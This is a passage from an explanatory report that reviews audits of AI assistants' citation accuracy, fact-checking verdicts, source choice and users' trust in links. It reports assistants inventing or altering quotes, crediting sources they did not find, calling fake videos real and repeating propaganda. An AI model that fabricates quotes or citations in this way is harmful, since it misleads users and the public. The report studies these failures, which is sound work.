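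The study's method may have encouraged this. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini credited the requested source without finding its pages. People in arguments seldom give such instructions, so they would probably see fewer false credits of this kind, but they would still find links missing.

Another result from the same study seems more relevant to public arguments, where people like to use damning quotes. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotes attributed to the union and the city council that appear nowhere in the cited pages. In a third quote, it changed the union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

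The journalists were often judging how assistants had treated their own organisation's work. They knew the material well, but their employers want more control over how AI companies use it, and the report calls on regulators to act. Someone with no stake might have rated some of the "significant" issues as minor. The invented quotes and the answers without links are harder to dismiss.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested a wider range of products, including deep research modes. They ran 303 questions through nine systems, with results as of 27 August 2025. The questions comprised 168 on contested public issues and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. These are the results for the deep research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary search:

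| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
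| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% | 11.2% |

The two GPT-5 rows matter most for someone like Pete. About four in five citations supported their statements in deep research mode, but fewer than one in three did in ordinary search, which is what a person will use if they want an answer before the thread moves on.

Some of these numbers look doubtful. By the paper's own averages, a Perplexity deep research report had about seven relevant statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate, so it's hard to see how 97.5% of its relevant statements could lack support. GPT-5's 12.5% is also odd, because its scores for relevant statements, source necessity and citation thoroughness are all exactly 87.5%, which is unlikely for measures that count different things. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. The broad finding that many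 citations failed in every product doesn't depend on any one of these figures, but the exact ranking of products might.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

DeepTRACE also measured balance, using the 168 contested questions. These came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, and their wording favoured one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer is *one-sided* unless it contains at least one statement for the view in the question and at least one against it. A one-sided answer is also *overconfident* if a language model rates the confidence of its wording five out of five.

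Every system in the table gave one-sided answers more than half the time. Perplexity's ordinary search did so in over 83% of cases, and more than 90% of its answers were very confident in tone. The deep research modes hedged more, so few of their answers counted as overconfident. Their answers could still be one-sided, as 94.8% were in Copilot's Think Deeper mode, where none were overconfident. GPT-5's deep research mode argued for a ban on bottled water when the researchers asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when they asked why we should not.

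It is debatable how bad this is. Someone who asks why we should ban bottled water is asking for reasons in favour, and a librarian would probably give only those. On some questions the evidence lies mostly on one side, and insisting on a statement for the other would make the answer worse. The trouble starts when someone shares the answer outside the conversation. If Pete asks why the speed limit failed and posts the reply under Joan's claim, readers may think it answers whether the limit failed.

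The measure is also lenient in another respect, because a single sentence for the other side was enough for a report to count as balanced. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half still didn't count as balanced. Many of the answers that did count may also have been heavily lopsided.

The definition of overconfidence is also narrower than the everyday one. Under this definition, a balanced answer is never overconfident, however sure it sounds, and neither is a false claim in cautious language, so the measure doesn't show how well calibrated an assistant is.

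### Why the rates differ so widely

Results depend a lot on the task. An assistant that has to find the one page a quotation came from can fail in ways that aren't possible when any good page will do. A model without search has to recall references from memory. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* studies this in intensive care for brain conditions and describes the study as a conservative baseline. Its results apply to Pete only if his assistant answers without searching.

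The invented bus example showed that strictness matters just as much. Whole answers fail more often than single statements, and a statement is more likely to pass if any listed page can count as support. Auditors also have to decide how to count partial support. DeepTRACE's judge could answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the grid records only yes or no. If a page gives the number of deaths and the sentence adds a cause, the result depends on whether "partial" counts as yes or no.

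Even the count of dead links depends on method. In the main test by Rao and colleagues, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were dead. In the correction experiment, which used a fifth of the questions and classified links differently, the rates before correction were 16.0% and 4.9%, reversing the models' order. GPT-5.1 also cited Reddit so often that counting Reddit's blocks on automated visitors as dead links would have raised its rate in the main test to 26.7%.

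Automated judges add errors of their own. DeepTRACE relied on about 80,000 judgements by a language model, and in a check of 100 of them the correlation with human judges was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. Whether such errors cancel out depends on how accurate the assistant is. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good citations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, an assistant whose citations are right half the time will correctly score 50%, but one whose citations are right 95% of the time will score only 86%. As assistants improve, a larger share of their apparent failures will be the judge's mistakes.

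Readers can learn little from a product's name about what the auditors tested. GPT-5 behaved very differently depending on the mode. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers across all the broadcasters in the EBU study, but in about 47% of the answers that the BBC collected. Differences in language, choice of questions and raters' habits could all have contributed to this gap.

### Has citation support improved?

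The best evidence of a trend comes from the BBC, which ran similar tests about six months apart. In December 2024, 51% of the assistants' answers about the news had a significant issue, compared with 37% in May and June 2025. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The number of answers with no direct link fell from 25 to one.

The samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the methods differed slightly. The overall drop is probably too large to be chance, but chance could explain the smaller fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been greater than the measured one.

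No other audit offers as good a comparison. SourceCheckup found that 30% of statements lacked support and DeepTRACE found 58.9%, but they used different questions, judges and products, so these figures don't show that assistants got worse between 2024 and 2025. The rate of fabricated links shows no clear trend either. It was almost the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

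The newest models with published rates in these audits, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones. In a broader check for 2026, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, but were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. That suggests sourcing is still a weak point, though the report gives no rate to compare with the earlier ones. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and a tool like urlhealth could already remove most dead links. Only a new audit of current products could show how often the remaining links support the sentences beside them.

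## Are the verdicts right, and which sources do they rest on?

A chatbot's claim can be false even when the page it cites fully supports it. In 2026 staff at Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and voiced concerns about the mayor's policies. The links beside this claim led to fake news articles.

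Checking a verdict also means checking its sources. Assistants do fairly well on claims that have circulated for a while, but much worse on new pictures and videos and on subjects that few reliable pages cover.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Posts on X aren't labeled true or false, so researchers compare the assistants' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers often disagree with each other, which limits how closely an assistant's verdicts can be expected to match theirs.

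An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared two bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts from 2025. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The paper described both bots' rates as significantly lower than the fact-checkers' rate. The later version covers 188 posts rated by three hired professionals. According to Wack and Warren, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of them, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

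The gap has shrunk from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. With 188 posts, chance could easily shift either figure by three or four points, so the later data show no clear difference. The early result suggested that Grok was a worse fact-checker than a professional, but it now seems to disagree with a professional about as often as another professional would. More than half of the change came from a 4.7-point fall in the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, and the rest from a 3.4-point rise in Grok's agreement with them.

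Matching the fact-checkers is a modest achievement for Grok. The two fact-checkers disagreed on 40.7% of posts. If each post has one right rating, at least one of them was wrong every time they disagreed, so their error rates must average at least 20%. Many of the disagreements were probably over borderline posts, though. Two professionals could easily differ on whether Joan's "halved" makes her post false or only partly false.

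The same agreement rate can also come from different kinds of mistakes. Fact-checkers might disagree with each other mostly about exaggerations, while Grok might judge exaggerations well but call a fake photograph real. Both patterns could produce agreement near 58%, but the second would do more harm in a public thread.

The early version also tested Grok through its API, which developers use to connect their own programs to a model. The API models agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. So in 2025 xAI had models that gave better verdicts than the bot on X. The bot may have done worse because it had to reply quickly and briefly, or because it picked up errors from the thread.

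### Agreement between Grok and Perplexity

The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, and on the remaining third they disagreed more mildly. If the claims they contradicted each other on can be settled, one bot must be wrong each time, so at least 6.8% of the two bots' verdicts on these posts were the opposite of the truth. The real share is probably higher, because both bots can be wrong about the same post.

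Wack and Warren ran a similar check on Grok's verdicts from early 2026. They took 600 queries, 200 each for posts Grok had called true, false and mixed, and used Sonar, Perplexity's search model, to assess each post's central claim. Where Sonar produced a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

The apparent big improvement on 52.6% is hard to judge because the new figure leaves out the mixed verdicts, where most mild disagreements would fall. Flat contradictions are easier to compare. About 78% of Grok's answers in that study were a clear "true" or "false", and Sonar contradicted about 18% of those, or roughly 14% of all answers, almost the same as the year before. Someone who dislikes one bot's verdict therefore has perhaps a one in seven chance of getting the opposite verdict from the other.

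Sonar judged the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases with mixed verdicts that it could resolve. Grok may have been marking posts down for details while Sonar looked only at the main point. In the speed limit thread, one assistant could call Joan's post mostly right because deaths fell a lot, while another, using the same figures, could call it misleading because deaths didn't halve.

### Settled questions and breaking news

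In autumn 2026, Full Fact tested chatbots on questions that mostly had settled answers, ranging from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance. On some of the more sensitive civic questions, none of the chatbots repeated the misinformation Full Fact was looking for.

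Their errors were more mundane. Some answers gave an old figure or policy as current, and others applied a rule from one of the UK's four nations to all four. An official page can easily lead to either mistake, since it may be out of date or cover only England. The answer then matches a reputable source but is wrong for the person who asked.

Breaking news is much harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies said that it showed real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave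 opposite answers within the same minute.

A bot this inconsistent is easy to exploit. If each reply had a 31% chance of confirming the video, and the replies were independent, someone who asked five times would have an 84% chance of getting at least one confirmation to show other people.

Grok's replies improved once the Community Note was up, largely because people had checked the video and written down the result. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the earliest screenshot of it and cited it 67 times, although it still sometimes called the video real.

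Some wrong verdicts cited accurate sources. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok sometimes called it authentic and cited reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports covered real strikes but did not mention the video. An assistant that searches for pages about the event will find many reports that seem to support a fake video consistent with the news.

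Grok did better on a rumour from the same war that didn't require judging a picture. A post with over four million views alleged that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani had been working for Israel and had found safety there. DFRLab reviewed more than 170 of Grok's answers and found that Grok consistently replied that it couldn't verify the claim. The original poster had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke.

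Pictures and videos were still the main weakness in 2026. From February, Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about viral claims to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models just before publishing its own articles on those claims. In five months it listed 39 major errors. Of the 33 made before publication, 27 concerned a picture or video. Grok and two other models accepted a fake image of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and ChatGPT mistook a clip from a video game for footage of Israel's missile defences. Full Fact didn't say how many answers were right, so we can't calculate an error rate from its list. It was also testing false claims that had already fooled people.

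Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro made several of the errors, and Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the published fact-checks could have helped. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. This objection is stronger, because a model that receives only a link may not see the picture. A model that couldn't see it should have said so, but a user who uploads the image might get a better answer.

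After Full Fact published its articles, the models often corrected their answers, sometimes citing those articles. All the models that had got the Ryanair picture wrong changed their answers. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real, and Grok corrected its answer about a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

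ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similarly mixed record during the 2026 Middle East conflict. Grok sometimes missed manipulated images, but in other cases it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. But people most want a verdict in the first hour, before anyone has written a page that would help the assistant answer correctly.

### Foreign propaganda and ordinary search

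Someone who doesn't ask an assistant will probably use a search engine, which may be no better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an August experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In it, popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots but still challenged the stories more often than not.

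This makes sense, because if a search returns one page with a false story and another that debunks it, a chatbot can explain which to believe, while a search engine leaves that to the reader. AI summaries could do the same, but a small, fast model usually writes them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from December 2025. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the only one that contained this claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

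Google seems to know about the risk, since its Overviews appeared for only 8.1% of trending searches in that study, and for 4.8% of those that had begun trending in the previous five days. A search engine can leave out its summary when the facts are unclear, whereas Grok usually replies when someone tags it.

The results of NewsGuard's audits depend heavily on what counts as failure. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of answers repeating false claims almost doubled, from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers debunked the claim, the share of debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%.

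*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard audit, counts refusals as failures. It found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal is a failure when someone needs a correction, but it does less damage to a public thread than a false verdict would.

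The language of the question also affects the answer. NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave the false figure of more than a third of the population and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. People in a multilingual thread who ask the same question in different languages could get answers based on different propaganda sources.

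Citing state media isn't always a mistake, because an assistant may do so to report what a government claims. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) summarises work by an American think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in which state-aligned media appeared in 57% of answers about global conflicts. That finding is therefore compatible with NPR's more encouraging result. The damage comes when an answer presents such claims as fact. In the weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

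### Better evidence or better reasoning?

Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues tested whether assistants need better evidence or better reasoning. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes their study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models rated more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had checked over 18 years. They had to match PolitiFact's rating for each claim, choosing from six labels that run from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

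The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For a single label:

- precision = the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's
- recall = the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model also gave
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the six labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

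From memory alone, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3, which is close to guessing. Reasoning modes added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved OpenAI's models' scores, often because they found PolitiFact or another credible source, while Google's models rarely retrieved anything useful. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the most relevant summaries. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best went from 0.27 to 0.90.

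The low scores may understate the models' accuracy, and the high scores may overstate it. A model that answers "mostly true" where PolitiFact chose "half true" gets no credit, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. The curated evidence also came from PolitiFact, so it presumably often contained the rating the models had to predict. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply an existing fact-check very well when given one, but not that they can check a new claim, even with good evidence.

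Still, this fits what happened on X and in Full Fact's trial, where models improved once a correction existed. It also means assistants partly repackage the work of professional fact-checkers and Community Notes writers. Few of these people will look into road deaths in Joan's city, so for her thread the assistant has to work from whatever pages its search returns.

### Which pages assistants choose

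Assistants mostly cite reputable sources on well-covered political claims. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources cited by search-enabled models in DeVerna's study "Generally Credible". The sources leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The study can't show whether this lean comes from the models, their search tools or the range of outlets that cover these claims.

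Results are less reassuring on subjects that attract misinformation. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and the Chinese assistant Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five such topics. Perplexity cited the most credible sources. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often when the topic was sensitive.

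Whether an assistant uses worse sources than an ordinary search depends on the assistant. Grossman and colleagues compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries in December 2025. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either list:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The average overlap between Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18. Each list had about nine pages, so a typical pair of lists shared about three. Gemini and ordinary search overlapped slightly less, at 0.16. Overviews and Gemini overlapped least, at 0.11, although Google makes both.

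The differences in quality were smaller. For questions about what American politicians were known for, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% for Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. Almost no rated sources were in the lowest category. Only about half of the sources were rated, and the unrated ones may well be worse, since small or new sites are less likely to be rated.

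Gemini's sources are weaker partly because some good publishers block it. The study found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times and *Nature*, that appeared in Google's results but never in Gemini's. All of them block a Google crawler that collects material for Gemini. Their commercial reasons are understandable, but an assistant may then answer a political question without using the outlets that covered it best. Compared with ordinary search, Gemini relied more on Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia.

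*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in an OpenAI model. The study ran 11,000 real search queries through GPT-4o-mini with web search. Encyclopedias and reference works made up 27.3% of the model's citations, compared with about 10% of Google's ordinary results, and news outlets made up 7.2%, compared with 1.7%. Social media and forums made up 0.1%, compared with 13.4%. This mix is probably better for someone checking a fact, though it would also exclude a forum where local drivers were the only people discussing a speed limit.

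Models from different companies also rely on different sources. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok often used the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Grok's use of the Times is a little surprising, since xAI had once instructed it to assume that media sources were biased.

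An answer's tone gives little warning that its source is weak. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% less common when GPT-4o-mini searched than when it answered from memory. The paper describes confident language as preserved, but its own figures show that words of certainty also fell by about 30%, so the main change was toward plainer wording. Plain wording may be justified when the source is good, but when the source is a satirical post, the reader loses a useful hint.

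### Pages written by AI, and pages written for it

Assistants increasingly cite text that other AI systems wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages it checked as AI-generated.

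| Assistant | Share of cited pages classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed AI-written pages at the same rate in the main study, their true share would be about 23%. This correction is rough because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

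AI-generated text can be accurate, and a council might use a model to draft a page about its own figures. But the text may be unchecked, so a model's mistake can end up on a website, where another assistant can cite it as evidence. Of these AI-generated pages, 97.1% came from outside the 25 sites that the assistants cited most, so a reader would seldom recognise the site's name.

Some people now build websites mainly for assistants to read. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide that one man controls. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the 2026 midterms and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used established non-profit voter guides, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. An audit of Claude's sources could therefore have gone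 out of date between the two rounds.

The tactic has been used to support more than one party. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT was citing websites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers. These sites appeared in 19 answers about competitive House races, or about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 published stories were all about McCann.

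A site that covers only one candidate can't support a comparison between candidates, though McCann may have had the most detailed plan and the cited page may have supported the sentence. A reader would have to look beyond the linked page to notice that the site leaves out the other candidates.

Sites like these probably work best on subjects that few other sources cover. Thousands of articles discuss a presidential candidate, but few discuss affordability in one House district, so 16 stories can make up a large part of what a search finds. A city's speed limit is an even smaller subject, so a campaign group on either side of Joan and Pete's argument could publish a few pages of selected figures, and an assistant might find little else. Better filtering would help and seems feasible, since Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same fake newspapers.

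## Why do people trust an answer with links, and do they check?

To see what was wrong with the Kalamazoo Beacon, a reader had to leave ChatGPT's answer and look around the site. Researchers have found that people follow links only about 1% to 12% of the time, depending on the product and setting. Links still make people trust an answer slightly more, and in the largest experiment, invented links increased trust as much as real ones.

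### When relying on a link makes sense

Leaving a link unopened is often reasonable. A check is worth a reader's time when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check will uncover a mistake, L is what the reader would lose by believing the mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Someone scrolling past Joan and Pete's argument loses almost nothing by being wrong about road deaths in another city, so even a 30-second check costs them more than it is worth. Pete has more at stake and should probably look. The trouble is that L counts only the reader's own loss. If fifty readers each sensibly decide not to bother, the mistake stays up in front of all of them.

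Readers who don't check the links use credibility heuristics to decide how much to believe an answer. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises a standard psychological account, in which people process information carefully when they have the motivation and mental capacity, and otherwise judge by simple cues such as the length of a message. In a 1978 experiment, people went along with a request whether the reason given was real or bogus. A link may similarly persuade readers who don't open it, even if the source doesn't support the answer.

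How much a cue should count depends on how much more often it comes with true claims than with false ones:

odds after seeing a link = odds before × (share of true claims with a link ÷ share of false claims with a link)

Suppose people arguing on an old internet forum gave links for 40% of their true claims and 10% of their false ones, because a page that supports a false claim is harder to find. A reader who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that to 80% on seeing a link. An assistant can add links very easily. If it adds them to 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones, a link should raise the same reader's estimate only to about 51%.

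Real assistants seem closer to the second case. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told chatbots to cite their sources. Citation rates ran from 86% for Hindi news to about 94% for news from the US and Canada, and a model's citation rate was a poor guide to its accuracy. A link usually means that the assistant searched, which is some reason to prefer its answer to one from memory. But links don't help a reader find the inaccurate sentences in that answer, because those sentences have links too.

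### Experiments on links and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants saw answers to searches on nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied whether it appeared as ordinary search results or as an AI answer, and whether the AI answers had links. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

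Links increased both trust and willingness to share, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. But when Li and Aral looked at each of the nine subjects separately, links clearly raised trust on only three: inflation policy, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. The other six included gun control, immigration and climate change. People may already have firm views on these subjects, which would reduce the effect of links, but small effects are also harder to detect when the data is split nine ways.

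The result for invented links is less serious than it sounds. The text was identical, so the links didn't lead anyone to believe a worse answer, and a broken link looks like a working one until someone clicks on it. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answer. People who reported the most trust clicked more too, but spent less time evaluating what they saw.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants each ask a website ten questions of their own in March 2024. The website passed the questions to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either the top Google results for the answer or random pages from other people's questions. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 with no citations,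 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and four more added almost nothing.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. It was only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher with random citations than with none, depending on how one combines the published figures. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten of them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The data are consistent with random citations raising trust slightly or not at all.

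Most participants also probably could not have told random citations from relevant ones. Each citation was a bare number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 9.8% of the answers with citations. If these answers alone produced the average trust gap of 0.27, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points, but the randomly cited answers that people checked still had an average trust rating of 7.55. Some of the gap is probably due to chance.

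Trust was lower among people who checked, but Ding and colleagues didn't assign anyone to check, so suspicious people may simply have checked more. Ding and colleagues interpret the result this way, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Consistent with this, people's trust ratings didn't drop on the next few questions after they discovered an irrelevant link, though they should have if the discovery had damaged trust in the chatbot.

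People also prefer answers with more citations when they choose between assistants. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, built a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed assistants and voted for the one they liked better. The researchers fitted about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025 to a Bradley-Terry model, which in simplified form is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + βx))

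Here s is the difference in the two assistants' overall strength, x is the difference in some feature of their answers on a standardised scale, and β is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, β was 0.21, so between two equally strong assistants, the one that led by one unit on the standardised citation scale would win about 55% of the votes.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient (β) was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so an answer with a one-unit lead in either would win about 57% of votes. These are correlations, and an answer with many loosely related links may be better researched in other ways. Still, a company that tunes its assistant to win votes like these may gain almost as much from an irrelevant link as from a supporting one.

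### How often people open the links

Click records are better evidence than surveys of whether people check sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers collected the Overviews in April and counted at most three sources in each. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

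Google shows Overviews for particular kinds of question, so that comparison can't prove that Overviews reduce clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this in early 2026 with 1,065 American participants, using a browser extension that hid Overviews from a random group. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, against 0.61 for people who couldn't. An article by the same researchers in ProMarket gives a slightly larger drop, of 39.8%. Hiding the Overviews made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches. Some of the lost clicks would not have been checks, because many people click on a search result to find an answer, and the Overview had already given them one.

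*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and for 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit from it to another site in those ten months. Some ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, and people may have been writing a letter or fixing code, so the rate of visits is probably higher for answers with links.

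Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will check its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students checked ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked only about 12% of them. They were still highly satisfied with most of the assistants. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but Ding and colleagues found a similar rate of 9.8%, even though checking only required moving a mouse.

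Surveys produce much higher numbers. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by the AOP, a trade body for British online publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, and 34% said so for a Google search with an AI Overview (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The AOP has an interest in a low figure because publishers lose money when people don't click, yet its figure for Overviews is many times the 1% that Pew observed. The two figures measure slightly different things, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

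All these figures come from people who were using a search page or a chat themselves. Onlookers in a public thread probably check even less, but only one of them has to open the link and report back for the others to learn what it says. Suppose 44 people see a reply from Grok, which was roughly the median audience in the spring of 2025. If each independently has a 1% chance of opening the link, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them will. If each has a 5% chance, that rises to 90%. The person the verdict went against has the most reason to check. But this is only possible if the reply has a link, and most of Grok's replies to fact-checking requests in early 2026 had none.

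### Tone, warnings and search results

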